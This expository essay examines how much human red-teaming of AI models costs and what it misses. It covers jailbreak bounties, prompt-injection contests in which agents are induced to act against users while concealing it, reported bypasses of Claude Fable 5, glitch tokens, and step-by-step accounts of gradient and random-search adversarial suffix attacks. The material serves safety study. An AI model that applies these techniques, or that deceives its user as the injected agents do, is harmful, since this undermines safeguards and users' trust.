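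The prototype was also much stricter than a commercial product could be, and would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. In the public demonstration, which used a system whose safeguards covered only chemical weapons, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants (one of them a team) did so on the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. The demonstration may therefore understate the time a real attacker would need.

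A bounty may find nothing because the right people did not take part. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage design sent 569,000 prompts without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, although Cunningham and colleagues add that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore found none because of who took part and the methods they used, but without the outside experts' findings, its result would have seemed to show that the safeguards had no universal jailbreaks.

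Claude Fable 5 is a less clear case. According to HEAL Security, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of external testing before the launch had produced no universal jailbreak. Within days, a well-known red-teamer who calls himself Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed the safeguards with several AI agents working together. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed the alleged jailbreak. Even if he had bypassed them, an attack by a group of AI agents doesn't show that another 1,000 hours of manual work would have found the same fault.

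Because successes are so rare, a campaign can also miss a fault by chance. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, as in the public demonstration, and discoveries occur at random, a 1,000-hour campaign would find none about 76% of the time. The rate comes from a single discovery, so the true percentage could be quite different, but 1,000 hours is clearly too short to rule out faults of this kind.

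The same problem affects comparisons between designs. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final design had the lowest rate of serious faults, at one in 198,000 prompts, against five in 569,000 for the two-stage design. At the two-stage design's rate, 198,000 prompts would produce 1.7 serious faults on average, with a 48% chance of at most one. At the older design's rate, the average would be 3.7 and the chance 12%. These calculations assume that the prompts were independent, which they were not, and the organisers had also changed four of the eight questions and improved the instructions between campaigns. One serious fault is too little evidence to establish that the final design is the strongest, though it may well be.

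The choice of questions also affects how much effort it seems to take to break the safeguards. In the bounty on the prototype, only four reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. The same safeguards would probably have looked much weaker in a campaign with ten questions like the easiest.

### Time to a first jailbreak

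The UK institute's times avoid some of these problems, because its experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. For biological misuse, finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier of the two models and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. At $100 an hour, the cost rises from $17 to just over $700.

The two times measure different work. The expert looked up an already public attack and applied it to the earlier model, but for the later model, the expert had to invent a new one. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

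Xander Davies, who works on this testing at the institute, calls the time needed to find an attack "a pretty rough metric". In his December talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), he explains that his team has attacked models for two years and uses more sophisticated methods whenever the defences improve. The seven-hour figure therefore leaves out earlier work that the attack relied on. If the team has become faster in the meantime, safeguards improved by more than the factor of 40 suggests.

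Some jailbreaks are still quick and cheap despite better defences. Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes the differences mainly to how much each company invests in safeguards, and companies have put much of that effort into a narrow set of biological requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that two of four leading models could be jailbroken for less than $300 each.

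These figures do not support the broadest claim about expert time, that people are too slow to find serious faults in new models. Finding one universal jailbreak for each of ten kinds of harm in two products would take 140 hours, at seven hours per jailbreak. One expert could do that in about a month for $14,000. Most categories would take much less time than biology.

After finding a jailbreak, a red team still needs to find out what other faults remain and whether each repair works. The Decoder reports that the UK institute's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify the final version. The institute had shown in six hours that the safeguards had a serious fault, but it would have had to attack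 the new version to find out whether OpenAI had fixed it.

### More products and more kinds of risk

Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products, or nearly two operations a month. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the growing number of products and the wider range of risks made fully manual testing impractical.

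New abilities increase the range of risks because they give attackers more methods to try. Microsoft's testers found that one model usually refused typed illegal requests but often complied when the same instructions appeared as text in an image. A team that had tested only typed prompts would have thought the model fairly safe. Attackers can also use sound, and agents that can use other programs can do more damage when an attack succeeds.

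Microsoft responded with PyRIT, a free program that automates parts of the work and that its red-teamers use heavily. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it helped the team find important faults faster and examine more of the possible risks. They give no hours or costs from before and after its introduction, so the saving is impossible to calculate. Their statement about manual testing still deserves weight because they had tried to do the work by hand for years.

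They do not conclude that people have become unnecessary. One operation began with prompt injections in a language for which models have little training data. These revealed the names of internal functions in the product. The testers then used another injection to make the system write a script that called those functions and extracted private user data. People wrote all the injections by hand and needed to understand how the parts of the product fitted together.

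Such knowledge can also save time. A small model may be unable to read instructions in base64, a common way of encoding text as letters and digits, and testing it with base64 attacks would then waste effort. An experienced tester would skip those attacks, while a program with a fixed list would run every attack on it, although that might take very little effort.

### Preparing a campaign and finding time for it

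In OpenAI's account of its work with outside red-teamers, Ahmad and colleagues start a campaign by choosing the kinds of harm to test, then look for people with suitable knowledge and decide which version of the model they will use. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it wanted people who understood misleading pictures and social bias. A team assembled for one model may therefore be of little use for the next.

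Early access makes a campaign more expensive, because engineers may have to prepare versions without safeguards specially for it. Testing the finished product after its release avoids this expense and the risk of obsolete findings, but it exposes users to any fault before the red team reports it. To protect trade secrets, companies sometimes also have to refuse access to outsiders.

The usual compromise is a short testing period just before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, its report on testing the model, describes one example. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two preliminary versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI published the card on 23 April. SecureBio tested them without the biological content filters and mainly examined what the model could do. It did not systematically examine how well the safeguards resisted jailbreaks, and the released model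 differed slightly from the versions it had tested.

Eight days is enough time for a small team to find a jailbreak that takes one expert seven hours, but it might not be enough for one that takes 100 hours. OpenAI also opened a bounty for universal jailbreaks of the biological safeguards, in which invited and selected researchers attack the model after its release. This kind of bounty gives people more time, but it leaves the faults in a public product until someone finds them.

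Faculty, a British AI company, has said that outside testers sometimes get as little as 10 hours to test a system. Faculty sells an automated alternative, so it has an interest in making manual testing look rushed. If the figure is right, these testers could still break many weaker systems but would have little chance against the best-defended ones. Successful participants in Anthropic's bounties, which targeted such well-defended systems, reported working for 27 hours or more on average.

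In interviews published in August 2025, 11 of 15 red-teamers hoped for automated help with their work but did not rely on existing tools. This fits the experience of Microsoft, which built its own tool. A sample of 15 is too small to show how common the view is.

### Expertise, strain and untested uses

Red-teamers with the right knowledge are hard to hire. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked the model for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and Anthropic was not sure that they knew enough to tell whether the answers were dangerous. It suggested that specialist organisations run such tests instead. In the later bounties, a language model compared each answer with a list of facts from an unguarded model's answer, so the participants did not need to be weapons experts. This made judging much cheaper but created the weakness that participants exploited.

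When Cunningham and colleagues gave participants practice questions together with the marking schemes, the quality of the submissions improved. In the earlier campaigns, participants had evidently spent some of their hours on attacks that had no chance of a prize, because they had misunderstood what the organisers wanted.

Reading harmful material all day can also distress people. Anthropic warned its crowdworkers beforehand and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Its reviewers, who read conversations written by other people, could preview the harmful text and skip a conversation. Industry specialists had advised Anthropic that a sense of community helps, so it used only a small group of freelancers for the reviews and kept in touch with them through a shared chat. This precaution limited how many people were available to judge the conversations.

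In surveys, the workers mostly said they enjoyed the task and had few negative feelings. However, the reviewers' survey was voluntary, and people who found the work upsetting may have stopped before they received the survey. Child abuse and terrorism were among the less common topics in Anthropic's study, and testers who spend months on them might answer differently.

The choice of testers affects which users and situations a campaign considers. All of Anthropic's crowdworkers lived in the United States. Among the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 66% had at least a college degree, about twice the national share, and only one person was Hispanic. Ahmad and colleagues recommend choosing red-teamers with a range of languages, locations and backgrounds. Each added requirement makes recruitment harder, particularly when the same person must also understand law or medicine.

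Anthropic's instructions left the workers free to choose their approach, but the conversations still had obvious gaps. Nobody asked the models to write a harmful program, though they had been trained on computer code as well as ordinary text. Anthropic's staff found in informal tests that one model would produce offensive material if asked to play a malevolent character, but this role-play attack was missing from the 38,961 conversations. Anthropic could not see this gap in the workers' hours, pay or success rates, and discovered it only because its staff had also attacked the model.

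## What competitions and released models show about missed attacks

The role-play attack that Anthropic's crowdworkers missed was a readable prompt, so a larger or more varied group might well have found it. Contests with prizes provide some evidence on this, because hundreds or thousands of people attack the same systems. Product launches also provide some, because anyone can then attack the released system.

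### The indirect prompt injection arena

In late 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, ran a three-week public contest with help from the UK AI Security Institute and several large developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In each of 41 scenarios, an AI agent did a job for a user and came across text that the participant controlled, such as an email, a comment in a code file or an advertisement on a web page. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant wrote part of a marketing email and had to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

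An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply. The reply check excluded many attacks that would have done damage. For Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter of the attacks that produced the harmful action also passed the reply check, so the model's rate of harmful actions was about four times the attack success rate.

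Participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could read the whole preceding conversation, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked for safeguard classifiers to be turned off, so the results apply to models and not to finished products.

Not counting exact duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The $40,000 prize pool comes to $4.63 per success, about what a success cost Anthropic in 2022, when crowdworkers attacked much weaker models.

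The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of scenarios with at least one successful attack was much higher. People successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest (the other four belonged to a pilot round) and Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37, after about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5.

For any one of the other 24 scenarios, the contest cannot show whether Opus 4.5 was secure or people gave up too early. If people had spread their attempts evenly and every scenario had been equally hard, each would have received about 324 attempts and had a 20% chance of staying unbroken. About seven would then have stayed unbroken by luck. The actual number was 24, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others or attracted much less effort.

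OpenAI later ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a copy of the arena. Researchers made a similar comparison using a separate 2025 contest with over 500 participants.

### What a straight line of successes means

For every model, the number of successful prompts rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the contest. This growth would have slowed if people had been running out of attacks that worked. But a person can write many successful prompts from one idea, so the growth doesn't show that people kept finding new ideas.

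Suppose the bookshop tester tries her exam question on 400 novels and it works nearly every time. A graph of her total successes would climb in a straight line to almost 400, though she has found only one type of attack. The same can happen with a large group. If a model had 20 types of weakness, each equally likely to be behind any given success, the first 100 successes would reveal 19.9 of them on average. The next thousand would reveal almost nothing new, but the total would keep rising at the same rate.

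Several features of the arena made repetition likely. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario, so an attack with one word changed counted as a new attempt. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another. The organisers also added scenarios in the second wave, and participants could try old templates on them.

Steeper stretches in some of the curves also suggest reuse. For the Chinese models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, Dziemian and colleagues found that sharp rises coincided with the discovery of templates that worked in many scenarios. One participant supplied all 63 of the nearly identical successes from the most general template, which spanned 21 scenarios and nine models. Each of the next three most general templates also came from a single participant.

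If those four people had not entered, the contest might have recorded about as many successes, but it could have missed its most general attacks. Someone else might have thought of them later. However, the leading template used a fictional framing, a strategy that appeared in only about 3% of attempts, so few others were working on similar ideas.

A count of new attack types over time would show whether people were still finding new ones at the end, and a Good–Turing estimate would need a similar count. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, using language models for most of the labelling. They compiled this list after the contest from all the attempts, so it doesn't show when each strategy first appeared.

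The list does show that people concentrated on a few approaches. Just over half of the attempts offered a legitimate-sounding reason for the harmful action, while 0.6% switched between languages and 0.4% made emotional appeals. Switching languages succeeded in only 1.9% of the attempts that used it and emotional appeals in 1.6%, which may be why few people persisted with them. The best strategy succeeded in only 4.3%. Because an average attempt combined four strategies, these rates are weak evidence of how well any one of them would work alone.

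About 9% of attempts encoded or hid their text, some with invisible characters, so participants tried more than plain sentences. None of the 27 strategies involves searching for meaningless strings that happen to work. However, the researchers condensed the list from nearly 1,000 groups and may have dropped a rare strategy.

### A few people did most of the work

The 50 most active participants, 11% of the total, made about 88% of the attempts and had about the same share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues attribute this to a small number of skilled people, but persistence may explain more of it than skill. If the same 50 people led in both attempts and successes, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and had more successes because they tried more often.

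Fifty of the 464 participants averaged about 4,800 attempts each, or more than 200 a day for three weeks. Nobody is likely to have that many original ideas, so most of these attempts must have been variations on earlier ones. The other 414 averaged about 79. The figure of 464 participants therefore overstates how many people searched hard, as Anthropic's figure of 324 crowdworkers did.

There is also some direct evidence that people missed attacks. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on all the models. About 67 worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Only 44 of the selected attacks had come from people attacking Opus 4.5, so at least 20 or so that had broken other models also broke it. A few of these may have been among the successes on Opus 4.5 that the researchers didn't select. Participants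 had either never tried the rest on Opus 4.5 or had tried them without success.

Luck matters because the same attack does not work every time. In the reruns, attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time, but often not much more. A tester who drops an attack after one failure will therefore discard some that could work on another try. Retrying failed attacks can find these without new ideas.

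### Earlier contests

Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, measured repetition more directly. Teams first built defences to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret string, then tried to extract the secrets behind other teams' defences. The attackers' 5,461 successful conversations began with only 1,548 different first messages. When only the first 20 characters are compared, the number of different openings falls to 408, about one for every 13 successful conversations.

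Openings are a crude measure of an attack's type, because two conversations can start with the same greeting and continue with different attacks, and one idea can have many openings. Teams also had reason to repeat an attack, because they had 44 defences to break. Still, the number of successes clearly overstated how many different attacks people had tried.

Every defence failed at least once. Teams often assumed that other teams had built defences like their own, and Debenedetti and colleagues report that they were right. This helped attackers guess the defences they faced. It also mildly supports the idea behind the coverage claim, that people tend to think of the same things.

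Gray Swan's agent red-teaming challenge of March and April 2025 was much larger, with 44 scenarios, 22 models and $171,800 in prizes (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*). Participants found successful attacks on every model in every scenario.

| Contest | Attackers | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret extraction, 2024 | 65 teams | 137,063 | 5,461 | 4.0% |
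| Agent red-teaming challenge, 2025 | almost 2,000 people | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | about 3.4% |
| Indirect prompt injection arena, late 2025 | 464 people | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

The success rates are surprisingly similar given how much the tasks and models differed. Because contestants choose what to attack and organisers set the difficulty, this similarity does not show that models had not improved.

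The 2025 challenge paid some of its prizes for the total number of successful attacks, which rewards anyone who can reuse a template. One template, which needed only a new harmful request filled in each time, worked in 58% of the scenarios on one Gemini model and 45% to 50% on two others.

Zou and colleagues kept 4,700 of the better attacks from the challenge and tried them on 19 models, including two that contestants had never attacked, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. Most models failed in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 queries per scenario, and the attacks also worked well on the two new models. The developers of those two models had evidently either not found these weaknesses or not fixed them, although contestants had found attacks that exploited them while working on other models.

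### The arenas of 2026

Gray Swan has made the arena a recurring event. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the AI developer Reflection's first model, the arena ran again in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August. Repeating the contest lets people attack new models soon after they appear, and new scenarios prevent them from simply resubmitting old attacks.

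On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its platform with its largest contest so far. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a $300,000 prize pool from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, with new scenarios every week until 2 November. The prize pool is more than seven times that of the late 2025 arena.

Money may not be enough to attract more attackers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack the leading models has shrunk. In 2024, clever contestants could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge, because the attacker has to set up the environment the agent works in. Gray Swan's online community still has about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson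 said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep people interested.

Gray Swan sells red-teaming, so it benefits if customers think skilled attackers are scarce. But Fredrikson also said that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new platform includes beginners' challenges and training certificates. If he is right, training can reduce the shortage.

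Developers' own tests before release are often much smaller than these contests. Reflection paid for 1,500 hours of outside red-teaming on Beam, covering 13 kinds of harm, an average of about 115 hours each. Its own staff, with some help from automated attackers, made more than 2,000 attempts in 96 hours, using a list of 19 families of attack. The average model in the late 2025 arena faced about 20,900 attempts, all prompt injections.

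The difference matters most for attacks that rarely work. If an attack succeeds on average once in 10,000 independent attempts, 2,000 attempts give an 18% chance of finding it, and 20,900 give an 88% chance. Reflection also entered Beam in the October contest, which should expose it to many more people.

### Claude Fable 5 after its launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, but with extra safeguards in Fable 5 that pass requests on some sensitive topics to an older model. This happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Only a small group of approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards.

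Fable 5 had been through far more testing than Beam. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic added that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually, and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones.

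Two reports of jailbreaks followed within days, one of them from Pliny the Liberator. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, he published examples along with what he said were the model's internal instructions. Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, and it has not confirmed that the instructions are authentic. The claim rests on his word and the examples he chose to post.

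The other report, from researchers at Amazon, led the US government to issue an order on 12 June barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the Amazon researchers got past the company's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had good reason to deny this if it could, so the bypass itself is well established.

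The importance of the Amazon technique is less clear. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It had also set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the Amazon technique falls within that margin. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes searching for vulnerabilities as a use the safeguards were supposed to block. Both descriptions can be true, since the safeguards block some things that are not very dangerous.

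Nearly all the details come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on the market. But outsiders who have the prompts can easily repeat the comparison with weaker models, and Amazon and the government had seen the original report. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also made the system flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

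Amazon's researchers took three days to find a technique that other testers had not reported in thousands of hours, but some of those testers may have seen something similar and moved on. Anthropic's description in June makes the technique sound like a fairly ordinary request in plain language. Testers looking for a universal jailbreak have little reason to write up a plain request that produces a result they could also get from weaker models. If that is what happened, the gap came from the testers' instructions. Telling them to report every unexpected answer would have closed it, but would also have produced many more reports to read.

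A launch also exposes a model to far more attackers than any test can. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 10,000 of the first 100 million users spent an hour trying to break it, that would total 10,000 hours, probably more than all the testing before the launch.

In July 2026 Pliny said that he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. Anthropic had written on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered one for Fable 5. Pliny is an experienced attacker, so his claim is a reason to suspect that such a jailbreak exists. But because he has not released it, others cannot check whether it works, how many kinds of request it works on, how reliable it is, or how much of it he wrote by hand.

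Anthropic is drafting a scale for such cases with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people can obtain it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on advantage over existing tools. A universal jailbreak would score high on the number of tasks, but low on availability as long as its finder keeps it secret. Such a scale would be more useful than a count of missed attacks to a developer deciding what to repair first.

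### Attacks that nobody reports

In both Anthropic's early campaign and the arena, people missed readable attacks that other people then found. That part of the coverage gap comes from having too few people, too few hours or too narrow a brief, not from a limit of human thinking. Developers can reduce it by paying for more people and hours and by broadening the brief. The contests cannot show how large the rest of the gap is, because their results don't include attacks that all 464 participants failed to think of.

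Some successful attacks go unrecorded too. Arena participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to ask for a judgement. They asked for one on only 67,634 of 271,588 attempts, and any success among the rest counted as a failure. In the 2024 contest, attackers occasionally extracted the secret in one conversation but submitted it from a new, empty one, for instance because they first wanted to check whether it was a decoy. In these cases, the data that Debenedetti and colleagues published label the conversation containing the attack as a failure.

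Contestants can win a prize by reporting an attack. Someone who breaks a released product may prefer to keep the attack and use it, and the developer may never hear of it. Partly for this reason, Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days so that it can look for jailbreaks. It can find only those that its monitoring or a human reviewer would recognise as attacks.

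## How automatic search finds prompts no person would write

Contest records contain only attacks that somebody thought of. A computer program can find others by repeatedly changing a string of tokens, measuring the effect on the model and keeping the changes that help the attack, even if the string means nothing to a person.

### Why meaningless text has an effect

A language model generates a response to twenty random word fragments by the same procedure it uses for a question about train times. Safety training uses a limited set of examples, mostly requests that a person might write. Nearly all possible strings look nothing like those examples, so the model's responses to them are largely an unintended result of training.

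Some meaningless strings have quite specific effects. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used a program to find gibberish that a model continues in much the same way as it continues a given ordinary prompt. For a small model trained on children's stories, one ordinary prompt was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." The matching gibberish begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz".

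When Melamed and colleagues removed tokens from the twins one at a time, they found that a single token, often a punctuation mark, usually had far more influence than the rest. Ordinary prompts followed a similar pattern. The twins used more tokens that were rare in the training data, perhaps because a model has had less training on those tokens and responds to them more strongly. Although twins and ordinary prompts led to similar text, a simple classifier could tell them apart by the model's internal activity.

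### Nonsense phrases and glitch tokens

Researchers were finding such strings before chatbots became popular. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) attacked a program that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labelled 86.2% of the positive reviews, but only 29.1% when the words "zoning tapping fiennes" were added to the front of each one. A single added word could reduce its accuracy to 46%, and ten words to 13%.

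The search began with a filler phrase such as "the the the" and used gradients to choose replacements that made the wrong label more likely across a batch of reviews. Wallace and colleagues excluded words with an obvious emotional meaning, such as "amazing", because the search might otherwise have returned them.

Some of the other triggers that Wallace and colleagues found were easier to explain. One model had to decide whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When they added the word "nobody", the model labelled 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. They connect such triggers to known biases in the training data. Someone who had studied that data could have guessed "nobody", but would have been very unlikely to guess "zoning tapping fiennes".

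In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that some tokens, now called glitch tokens, cause odd behaviour by themselves. They had been grouping tokens by how a model represents them internally, and kept seeing the same strange strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". A version of GPT-3 responded to some of these strings with evasions or insults, and once with "You are a banana." When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute", and it repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182".

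Readers who commented on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. The most active members' usernames apparently appeared so often in the text used to build the token list that each became a single token. The developers then seem to have left most of those posts out of the training text, so the tokens hardly ever appeared in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) attributes glitch tokens in many models to the same mismatch between the text used to build the token list and the text used for training.

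ChatGPT's behaviour changed within days of the report, but the general problem remains. Glitch tokens matter for safety because, according to *GlitchMiner* (2024), they can sometimes get past content filters. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a way to repair them without retraining the model.

A program can test every single token in a model's vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins had GPT-3 try to repeat all 50,257 of its tokens, then used ChatGPT to narrow the failures down to 374. They judged about 133 of these truly weird. Most of the others were word fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". A person testing one token a minute would need about 840 hours to test all 50,257.

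### Greedy coordinate gradient search

No program can try every string of 20 tokens, so a search for longer attacks needs guidance. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, after it. It then changes the suffix one token at a time.

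The program needs a way to measure whether a change helps even while the model still refuses. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the reply will begin with a particular phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it, because a reply that begins by complying will probably continue that way. The phrase has to repeat the request because a suffix such as "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make "Sure" a likely first word.

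If the prompt is *x* and the desired opening consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₕ, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

L(*x*) = −log [ *p*(*t*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) × … × *p*(*t*ₕ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₕ₋₁) ]

Each factor is the probability of one token of the opening, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss is zero if the opening is certain and rises as the opening becomes less likely.

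Suppose the bookshop's chatbot refuses to name a murderer, and the desired opening is "Sure, the murderer is". Ignoring the comma, the four words might have probabilities of 0.002, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.0004, so the loss is 7.8. Most of the loss comes from the first word, because each later word is fairly likely once the chatbot has written "Sure".

There are 640,000 ways to replace a single token in a 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000, and testing them all would take that many runs of the model for one step. GCG instead computes the gradient once, which gives a rough estimate of how each swap would change the loss. It uses these estimates to shortlist promising replacements for each position.

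The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing one token with another is a large change. The program therefore picks 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each and measures the actual loss. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts the next step with that suffix.

The table gives invented figures for three swaps in the bookshop example, starting from a loss of 7.8.

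| Swap | Estimated loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Second token becomes "teapot" | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| First token becomes "Tuesday" | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Third token becomes "gravel" | 6.6 | 8.4 |

The program keeps "Tuesday" because it does best when measured, although "Teapot" had the best estimate. The probability of the opening rises from 0.0004 to 0.0012, but the chatbot would still refuse almost every time. If each later step lowered the loss by 0.5, twelve more steps would bring it to 0.7, and the opening would appear about half the time. The finished suffix might be a jumble of unrelated words and brackets, because the procedure doesn't reward making sense.

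Measuring the true loss of possible replacements corrects many of the gradient's errors. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore uses a predicted gradient instead of a computed one. The prediction does not have to be exact, since the program still chooses each replacement by its true loss.

Small differences between search methods can greatly affect how often they succeed. At each step, AutoPrompt, an earlier method, considers swaps at only one preselected position, while GCG considers swaps at all positions. Zou and colleagues tested how often each method could make Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, produce exact harmful sentences. GCG succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt on 3%.

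#### One suffix for many requests

To find a suffix that works for many requests, the program looks for swaps that lower the total loss across all of them. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. In the bookshop example, the program would first find a suffix that gets the ending of one novel, then adjust it to work on more, adding novels one at a time. The total can also include losses from several models, which favours suffixes that don't depend on one model's quirks.

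Zou and colleagues used 25 harmful requests to find one suffix for each of two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they tried each suffix on 100 new requests, it worked on 98% of them for Vicuna and 84% for Llama, so each suffix was a universal jailbreak for its model. Suffixes optimised on several models also worked on some commercial chatbots that the program had never had access to.

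*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines how these suffixes work inside a model. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In the last few positions before the reply, the suffix takes up an unusually large share of the attention, and the harmful request has less influence. The effect is stronger for suffixes that work on more requests.

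A low loss doesn't guarantee a successful attack, a mismatch that *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) calls the objective gap. For example, the bookshop's chatbot might begin with "Sure, the murderer is" but continue with "a secret I have promised to keep", or it might invent a name.

People can also improve the prompts that automatic search finds. Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, but after one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each failed prompt, nearly all of them worked.

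### The same search by hand

In Zou and colleagues' experiments, a search for one 20-token suffix ran for 500 steps with 512 trials per step, or 256,000 evaluations. At one prompt a minute, a person would need about 4,270 hours to try that many, which is more than two years of full-time work.

Even that is too optimistic, because a person would get much less information from each trial. The program measures the probability of the desired opening directly, while a person sees only the reply. In the bookshop example, changing a token to "Tuesday" tripled the opening's probability, but only from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 830. A tester who sent each version ten times would almost certainly see 20 refusals, which wouldn't show that the change had helped. She would also have no gradient to suggest which of the 640,000 swaps to try.

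The figure of 4,270 hours is a good reason to think people will not find such suffixes by trial and error. It is a poor guide to how long they need to break a model, since no competent tester would work this way. The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed just over seven hours to find a universal jailbreak of a much better-defended model.

Nasr and colleagues describe existing gradient-search attacks as slow, expensive and in need of a lot of tuning. They consider gradient methods still unreliable on language models, because a small change in wording can change a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. They generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

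### Search without gradients

A program can search without gradients if it can see the probabilities of the model's possible outputs. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used random search in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024). Their program changes a few neighbouring tokens of a suffix at random and checks whether a compliant first word, such as "Sure", has become more likely. It keeps the change if so and undoes it if not. Most changes don't help, but the program can try thousands.

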